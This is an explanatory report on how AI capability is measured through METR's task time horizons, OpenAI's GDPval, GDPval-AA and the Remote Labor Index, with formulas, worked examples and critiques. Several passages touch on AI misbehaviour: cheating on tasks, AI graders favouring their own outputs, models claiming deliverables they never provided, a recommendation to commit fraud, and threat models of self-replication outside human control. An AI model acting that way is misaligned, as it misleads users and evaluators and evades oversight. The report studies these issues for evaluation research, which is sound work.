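# Measuring AI by Paid Work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the Alternatives to Task Time Horizons

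## The time horizon and the idea of testing AI on paid work

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An AI with a time horizon of one hour completes roughly half of the tasks that take a competent professional an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR evaluates AI models as an outside party so that policymakers and the public can follow the pace of progress. The Indian Express reported in *How do you measure an AI boom?* that Wall Street investors also study its chart of rising time horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

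A second family of measures tests AI on paid work. Researchers give an AI the kind of assignment that professionals are paid to do, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a video, and judge whether the finished work is good enough to hand over. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the best-known examples. People use both kinds of measure to estimate how well AI would do outside the test, and they rely on time horizons in particular to judge whether an AI could carry out a long plan of its own.

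### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. They defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If one professional needs 40 minutes and another needs 90, the task counts as a 60-minute task, because the square root of 40 × 90 is 60. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since often more than half of the human attempts at those tasks fail.

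Next, an AI model attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, a budget and repeated attempts. METR ran each model about eight times per task in the original study and now runs it six times. It scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold METR picks to represent human performance.

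The last step is to fit a success-duration curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a human:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task. The fit estimates h, the model's time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also gives less weight to each task that has many similar tasks in the suite, so that a group of near-identical puzzles cannot dominate the result.

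A hypothetical agent attempts three tasks ten times each. It succeeds eight times on a 15-minute task, five times on a one-hour task and twice on a four-hour task. With natural logarithms, a curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits all three results exactly, because when β = 1 the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which gives 60/75 = 0.8, 60/120 = 0.5 and 60/300 = 0.2. The agent's 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. The curve also gives it a 6% chance of success on a 16-hour task, which it has never tried. The fourfold gap between the two horizons is at the low end of the range reported by Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

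METR posts its current time horizon values in a tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it also corrects some misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would only help with that last third.

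The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and that the straight line is about right elsewhere. So an advance from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The step from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (about 40 minutes), falls mostly within the flat part of the curve, so it probably took less new ability than it appears to on the chart.

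### The task suite and its ceiling

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds and test single decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Code in the task environment scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The tasks are designed to be self-contained and well specified, so that a person or an AI can start without prior context.

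On this suite, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, most of which changed little. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. But Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for that figure runs from 5 to 66 hours.

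The newest entry in the tracker as of August 2026 is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it on 8 May with only a lower bound of 16 hours, and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has continued to measure AI capabilities, and its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

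The invented agent shows why a ceiling appears. Suppose a successor solves the four-hour task 80% of the time and METR has no longer tasks to give it. Its horizon is 16 hours if β = 1, 29 hours if β = 0.7, and less than 12 hours if β = 1.3. Only failures on longer tasks could show which β is right. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. She works at METR and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She still took it as a sign that her forecasts for 2026, made less than two months earlier, had been much too conservative. That seems a fair reading of an estimate that could be too high or too low.

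The horizons in the tracker are also for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The measured length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave real maintenance jobs from one of METR's code repositories to both outside contractors and the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. The AI models succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who has never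 seen the project.

In late 2026, a dispute broke out over whether METR's time-horizon chart applies to real research work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of the company's real internal research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that need four to eight hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply a 50% horizon of about three hours or less on OpenAI's own work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overestimate the length of real research task an AI can do.

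He may well be right about the extrapolations. But part of the gap could come from whose hours are counted. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code, then two to four of their hours could equal 10 to 72 contractor hours at the ratios that Kwa and colleagues found. METR's best horizons are in about that range. Those ratios come from four repairs in a single repository, so they justify only caution about the size of the gap. Success also varied widely with the kind of work inside OpenAI, where agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

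### What METR found about messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their tasks are too tidy, and they tried to measure how much this matters. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for which of 16 features it had, all of which tend to make real work harder. Some features concern the setting, such as whether it changes while the agent does nothing, whether a mistake can be irreversible, and whether a resource can run out. Others concern what the agent has to work out, such as how its work will be scored or where to find missing information. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

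The AIs did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8%. But the AIs improved about equally on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

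That offers only limited reassurance, because even the messier half of the tasks was not very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The parallel trends therefore come from tasks less messy than the work people most want to forecast. The team also picked features they expected to be hard for current models, which could bias the results in the other direction by making messiness look more harmful than it is.

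A task may also become more confusing for people without becoming harder for an AI. In one experiment, METR changed a task that involved finding a fact in a pile of documents by scrambling the file and folder names and removing the hint about which report to look in. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%, apparently because the hint had led it to search for a name that appeared nowhere and then guess.

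One of the 16 features, listed in the paper's appendix as "Is suboptimal behavior exploited", applies to tasks in which the AI competes against agents or programs that actively exploit weaknesses in its behaviour or output. METR included this feature but had almost no tasks to measure it with. Kwa and colleagues list as a limitation of the suite that no task involves interaction with other autonomous agents. A footnote elsewhere mentions five tasks in which the AI writes code that has to withstand an adversary. That adversary is presumably a fixed program, which would make the two statements consistent. The analysis uses the summed score, so it gives no separate figure for how much exploitation reduces an AI's performance.

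### From the employment test to the OpenAI Charter

The idea of testing AI on paid work is twenty years older than the time horizon. In a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, argued that real human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed an "employment test" of whether a program can do the jobs at which people are employed. In his lecture slides, Nilsson presented it alongside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and listed sample occupations that included receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. His test includes physical work and work among people, most of which later benchmarks leave out because an AI can only deliver files.

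In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, collected definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ranked the employment test as more demanding than the two tests listed before it. One was the coffee test, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The other required a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

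OpenAI made the idea part of its corporate policy. Its Charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a stricter standard than Nilsson's, because the systems have to outperform people with little supervision. It is also vaguer, because Nilsson had a list of occupations, whereas the Charter leaves open how to count "most" and who decides that a machine has outperformed a person. OpenAI's 2026 principles put much less emphasis on AGI, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

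Paid work is an appealing yardstick because a customer has already judged the task worth paying for, and the customer's satisfaction is a standard that does not depend on what code can score. Paid jobs also have much of the messiness that METR's suite lacks. But a client who pays for work wants it to succeed, so tests on such jobs provide little evidence about work that somebody else wants to fail.

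### Open-world competence and opposition

Open-world competence is the ability to reach goals in settings that nobody built for a test, where the instructions are incomplete, the agent has to look for information, and circumstances change. In the coffee test, for example, a guest in a strange kitchen has to find the filters, work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, and cope if the milk is sour.

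Opposition means other agents who notice what a system does and change their own behaviour to stop it, exploit it or outcompete it. For example, someone selling a used car faces opposition when she mentions that she is moving abroad on Friday, and a keen buyer responds by waiting until Thursday night to offer half the price. The guest looking for coffee faced a difficult kitchen but no opposition, because the kitchen didn't change in response to what the guest did. Skill at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee skill at the other, and a test can be very messy without containing any opposition.

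It matters which of the two a measure captures because people use time horizons as evidence about danger. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with the possibility that AIs could build weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves outside human control. They extrapolate their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029, and write that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm from such a system. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Witkin quotes that judgment in *Against the METR graph*, but he thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether such scenarios will come true. He builds much of his case on limitations that METR published itself, such as the absence of other agents.

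A short time horizon is at least some evidence of safety, since an AI that loses track of a software project after ten minutes is not going to run a month-long scheme. "Almost nothing" is therefore too strong. A long horizon is harder to interpret, because METR timed contractors whom nobody was trying to obstruct, whereas people would try to obstruct a plan that threatened them.

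## GDPval: expert judgment of office deliverables

GDPval is a benchmark in which experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a fellow professional's on the same assignment, without knowing which is which. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product because its tasks come from occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

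METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that code can score. A GDPval task may involve producing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering blueprint, and professionals in that field grade the result. GDPval therefore covers a much wider range of work than METR's suite. How closely it resembles real work depends on how OpenAI built the tasks and what it left out.

### Choosing the occupations

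*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Together they make up about three-quarters of GDP. The researchers picked the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, except retail, which yielded only four. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. This method favours large and well-paid occupations, and it is debatable whether economic value is the right basis for choosing AI tests.

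GDPval used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to decide which occupations are mainly digital. GPT-4o labelled each task as either manual work or "digital/knowledge work". GDPval then weighted each occupation's tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

The digital label is broader than it sounds. Counter and rental clerks qualified with a score of 64%, partly because GPT-4o classified answering the telephone and advising customers on how to care for goods as digital work. Registered nurses scored 81% and first-line supervisors of police 76%. Much of the work that qualified these occupations therefore involves dealing with people, which GDPval's tasks leave out.

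### Writing and pricing the tasks

OpenAI accepted about one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work that an expert judges. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster *GDPval* includes a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn one document of instructions and another of screenshots into a branded PDF guide for incoming members on how to book stays.

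At least three people reviewed each task, and five did on average. An AI also screened the tasks for problems, such as work that looked too simple. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation. Its own graders and outside testers use this subset.

Each task also has a dollar value. The expert who wrote the task estimated how many hours it takes, reviewers checked the estimate, and the researchers multiplied it by the median hourly wage for the occupation. Half of the public tasks take five hours or less, and half are worth $175 or less. The average value is higher, at $398, because a few tasks are much longer, up to 100 hours. These figures are estimates of labour costs. Nobody timed the work, which METR does for most of its tasks. The paper gives two averages for task length, seven hours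 in the main text and 9.5 hours in an appendix table for the public subset.

### Blind comparison and what parity means

The graders are other experts from the same occupation. A grader reads the request and the reference files, ranks unlabelled deliverables from AI models and from the professional who wrote the task, and explains the ranking in writing. In the first study, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt all 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about a working year of expert time.

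The blinding is imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI writing could have recognized it and let those feelings affect their judgment.

GDPval's headline score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which experts judge the AI deliverable better than or as good as the human one. It is tempting to read 50% as equality with professionals, but ties make that wrong. Suppose two equally good workers tie in a share t of their comparisons. They split the rest evenly, so each wins (1 − t)/2. Adding the ties gives the score that each of them would get:

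(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

When ties count as wins, two equal competitors each score 55% if they tie 10% of the time and 65% if they tie 30% of the time. A model that scores 50% with 10% ties has won 40 comparisons out of 100 and lost 50. The 2026 poster uses a "50% parity line" and counts several models as above it, but a model slightly above that line could still lose more often than it wins. If a tie counted as half a win, two equals would always score 50%.

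The win-or-tie rate also differs from the share of tasks that a model solves, because it depends on how good the human deliverable is and the grader does not have to decide whether either one is fit to use. A model can tie with a useless spreadsheet if the human's is just as useless, or lose with a usable report if the human's is better.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. It was still below parity, since it lost the other 52.4% of its comparisons. CoinGeek gives GPT-5's score as 38.8%, and TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GPT-4o's as 12.4%. Models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

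Scores have since risen a long way. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a score of 70.9% from December 2025, around the time of GPT-5.2. The 2026 poster puts the top model at roughly 74% and describes its method as blind comparison by experts. A model with that score loses about 26% of its comparisons, so it wins more often than it loses unless ties exceed about 48%. This is strong evidence that the best models now beat experienced professionals at this kind of assignment.

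Some of the rise could come from training aimed at such tasks. When OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, its performance improved. The 220 requests have also been public since September 2025, although OpenAI did not release the professionals' deliverables with them.

OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval from GPT-4o to GPT-5, whereas METR's time horizons grow exponentially. These findings are compatible because a win-or-tie rate cannot exceed 100%, and a gain of a few percentage points near the top may take as much new ability as a much larger gain in the middle.

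OpenAI also found that models complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. Those figures leave out the time an expert needs to check the result. The paper's appendix has a more useful estimate for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the work if it is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time (about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5), R is the time to review its work (109 minutes), H is the time an expert needs to do the task (404 minutes), and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough (0.39). The expected time with GPT-5 is about 360 minutes, only 11% less than the expert would need alone. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer than working alone. If w rose to 0.74 for GPT-5 and nothing else changed, the expected time would be about 219 minutes, a saving of nearly half.

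The researchers define w as the chance that the model's work is better than the human's. But their 39.0% for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8% that CoinGeek gives for wins and ties together, so w appears to include ties. Including them makes sense, because an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

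### How far the graders agree

Experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. GDPval measures their agreement by scoring each grade 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two grades is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. By this measure, agreement between two experts averaged 71%.

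GDPval also introduces an automated grader, a model based on GPT-5 that compares two deliverables using a rubric written by experts. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

Both agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because graders can agree by chance. Two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, and chance agreement is higher when a model usually loses. GPT-4o won about 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each favoured GPT-4o in a random 12.5% of cases, without opening the files, would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, at 39%, they would agree 52% of the time. GDPval did find the highest agreement on the weakest models, so an average across all models probably makes both the experts and the automated grader look more reliable than they are.

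The automated grader was also less reliable on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers link this to evidence that AI models tend to favour their own answers. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader judged them poorly, for example when checking the work required internet access. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and does not use it to replace experts. An automated judge also failed on the Remote Labor Index.

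Disagreement between experts affects the overall scores less, because averaging nine comparisons per task removes much of it. Averaging can't remove tastes that most graders share, such as a liking for polished slides. Disagreement also means that a model whose work was slightly better than the professional's on every task would still lose some comparisons, and so could not reach the top of the scale.

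### Why the models lost, and how badly

The researchers used an AI to sort the graders' written reasons into kinds of error. The table adds up the detailed figures from the later version of the paper. Each figure is a percentage of all the deliverables from one model.

| Model | Factual errors | Failures to follow instructions | Formatting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.7% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
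| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4% | 23.4% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4 | 3.2% | 22.6% | 9.0% |

Failures to follow instructions include leaving out a requested file, leaving out required content and using the wrong format. Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable but did not provide it. The first version of the GDPval paper reported that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems following instructions. The later figures don't support either claim, although the poster repeats the one about formatting.

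The errors in the table also account for only a minority of the losses. They add up to 18% of GPT-5's deliverables, but GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. Many of the other losses may have been due to differences in quality that are hard to categorize, such as a thinner analysis or a less convincing layout.

Some of the errors were easy to fix. GPT-5 had left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A longer prompt included instructions to convert its documents into images, look at them and correct what was wrong. This eliminated the black squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The higher win rate came from better checking, which is part of professional work but required no new knowledge of law or nursing.

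A lost comparison shows little about how bad the work was, so the researchers had other experts in the same occupations rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better. About 26% were for work unfit for use, and about 3% were for catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.

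GPT-5's score on these tasks depends heavily on the standard. It won or tied 39% of its comparisons and lost 61%. In these ratings, 29% of the losses were unfit for use or worse, which is about 18% of all its deliverables. If its wins and ties were all usable, which nobody checked, then about 82% of its work was usable. AI scores have been far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects.

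By the same arithmetic, about 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If such failures were independent, a series of 38 assignments would have about an even chance of including at least one. A high average score on separate tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could complete a long series of them unsupervised, although that failure rate may be tolerable for a single assignment that an expert will check. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may fail less often, but a win-or-tie rate does not measure how often they fail catastrophically.

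### GDPval-AA: models judging models

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. One example task in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show the right microphones, amplifiers and monitors for five musicians, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works in the same scaffold, with tools for running code and searching the web. It gets one attempt at each task and up to 250 turns, where a turn is one message plus any tool calls. Most models seem to need far fewer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Opus 5.

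The grading differs more than the set-up. GDPval-AA compares the work of two AI models, and AI models do the grading. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis picks one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Gemini judges every task that involves audio or video. A tie counts as half a win for each side, which avoids the parity problem.

Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On 26 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means that Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 82% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The margins of error are around 26 points, so the order of the top three could easily differ.

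None of these ratings shows how a model compares with a professional. According to a wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human work anchored the previous version's scale, but the current version uses DeepSeek's model instead. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested a similar change so that GDPval could keep separating models after they overtook the human baseline. With a model as the anchor, a rising rating can only show that AI judges rate a model's work above that of other models. Using three judges from different companies should reduce favouritism towards any one company's models, but it does little about preferences that all three judges share.

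### How realistic the tasks are

Patwardhan and colleagues list realism first among GDPval's advantages over earlier tests, and they have some evidence for it. Experts rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as the graders would expect in real work.

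Those ratings apply to work on assignments that someone has already written down. In the paper's limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that people often have to work out the context of a task and what to work on, whereas a GDPval request supplies the full context. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. A GDPval task starts after that conversation, with the request for the brief, and ends when the model submits its work, so the model never has to revise the brief in response to the client's feedback.

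GDPval also excludes tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. For some of the 44 occupations, that removes much of the job. Estate agents negotiate, social workers visit families, and customer service representatives talk to customers. In one task that TechRadar describes, the model must email a dissatisfied customer who wants to return a purchase. A real customer might lie about when the item broke or threaten to post a bad review. In GDPval, the customer never replies, so the model does not have to deal with even this mild opposition.

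The coverage is also narrower than the number of occupations suggests. The public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, which supports the claim to cover a majority. But they cover only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks the researchers counted in O*NET.

The researchers tested one of these limits by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work on these versions. GPT-5 did worse than it had with the full requests, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public subset, so its scores are not comparable with the main results.

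This is some of the most relevant evidence in the paper on open-world competence, because finding out what a task requires is a large part of working outside a test. But the paper describes no trial in which professionals who had never seen the task worked from the shorter requests. They would probably have done worse too, and without such a trial it is impossible to tell whether missing context hurts AI more than it hurts people. The answer isn't obvious, since scrambling file names in a METR experiment slowed people down while o1 improved.

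GDPval therefore improves on METR's suite by covering a wider range of work and having experts judge quality. But the two present work in a similarly neat form, giving the AI self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

The researchers call GDPval a first version and say they are working on more interactive tasks with more realistic context. In September 2026, a year after the release, OpenAI's page still described these as future plans, though OpenAI may not have updated the page. GDPval-AA does not let the model interact with the user either, and instructs it to make reasonable assumptions and write them down.

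## The Remote Labor Index: complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark in which AI agents attempt whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or the redesign of a bathroom, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. A single project may require a 3D model, a set of scale drawings and a video, whereas a GDPval task typically ends in an office document.

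When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. The Center built the benchmark with Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI says they chose freelance work because it gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

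These scores are far below those on GDPval, where GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons with professionals. It completed 1.7% of the RLI projects.

### From 550 projects to 240

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, sorts its jobs into 64 categories. The researchers excluded categories that did not suit the test and bought past work from freelancers in the remaining 45. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists 358 freelancers and 550 projects in the initial collection. The researchers then dropped projects with incomplete briefs, poor files or work that a reasonable client would not have accepted, which left 240 projects in 23 categories.

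Each project has a brief, any files the client supplied, the professional's finished work, and usually a record of how long it took and what it cost. One brief is for a web game called "Mega Merge", in which players combine falling objects into bigger ones. The game must work on phones and computers, stay under 5 megabytes, and have relaxing music and a satisfying sound when two objects merge. The researchers kept the clients' wording where they could, but replaced company names and logos with invented ones and blurred clients' faces.

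Half of the projects took the freelancer 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects are very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some of the prices are their estimates of a fair price. The projects are much longer than GDPval's tasks, which average between seven and ten hours.

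Many of the exclusions follow from the format. An agent works alone and hands over files, so the researchers left out work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that requires a team, such as project management. Evaluators also had to be able to judge each deliverable immediately, which ruled out search engine optimization because a website takes time to rise in the rankings. The researchers excluded desktop applications because the evaluators' web-based viewer could not run them.

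The researchers excluded content writing for a different reason: AIs could already do many of those projects. Excluding them makes the benchmark better at tracking progress, but it also means that the automation rate is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. If writing jobs made up a fifth of the projects and an AI completed 80% of them, a score of 15.8% on the other four-fifths would become about 29% overall. Leaving out client contact probably raises the score, because the test doesn't measure the advantage of a freelancer who is good with clients.

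With no client, agents also face nobody whose interests conflict with theirs. They are instructed not to ask questions, and each project begins after somebody has won the job and agreed a price. On Upwork, a freelancer may lose the job to a rival who bids $50 less, or have a client who keeps asking for one more free revision.

### One project from brief to verdict

In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) replaced by a marquise-cut stone (a narrow oval with pointed ends). The agent receives a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications. It has to deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic images of the redesigned ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

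An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's ring and then opens the AI's files in the viewer. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes, and in the first study they took 11.4 minutes on average. They can stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. They then rate the deliverable on a three-point scale:

1. It falls short of the professional's work, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
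2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

Claude Fable 5's ring looks good at first and is much better than those of earlier AIs. But the Center for AI Safety points out that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, have a crude rounded shape that a professional would not deliver. It concludes that a client would not accept the ring as finished work, so the ring adds nothing to the automation rate, the same as if the AI had submitted an empty folder.

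The scale has no proper rating for work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's. A ring of that quality does not deserve a 1, because a client might accept it, but it does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference does. Such work may be common. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, about half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar". RLI evaluators who strictly follow the comparison will fail work like this, although some clients would pay for it.

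Evaluators also know which deliverable is the human one, whereas GDPval's graders see unlabelled work. Knowing this could make the evaluators harsher on the AI, especially when a brief allows several good designs and the AI's differs from the human one they have just seen. To limit this problem, the training materials require evaluators to forgive the AI for any minor omission that the professional also made.

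Nobody has measured what a good human freelancer would score, either. The researchers describe no trial in which a second freelancer did the same projects and evaluators compared the results. A second jeweller of equal skill would sometimes produce a worse ring than the first, so an AI could match professionals while scoring well below 100%, as with GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

### Money and Elo ratings

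The automation rate gives a $20 job the same weight as a $20,000 one, so the benchmark also reports dollars earned, the total original price of the projects an agent completes. Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, had the best automation rate in the first study. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is less than half its automation rate because it succeeded on relatively cheap projects. GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4 ($1,180 versus $858) despite completing four projects to Grok 4's five. A single success can distort this metric, since the $22,500 project alone accounts for almost 16% of the money.

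A third metric, autoflation, measures how far AI reduces the total cost of buying all the projects. For each project, the researchers take the cheapest option that produces acceptable work, whether a human or any of the AIs. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do the first for $5. The total falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%. Scale Labs describes a related figure, cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project by a single agent. In the same example it would be about 32%, because every project counts equally regardless of its price.

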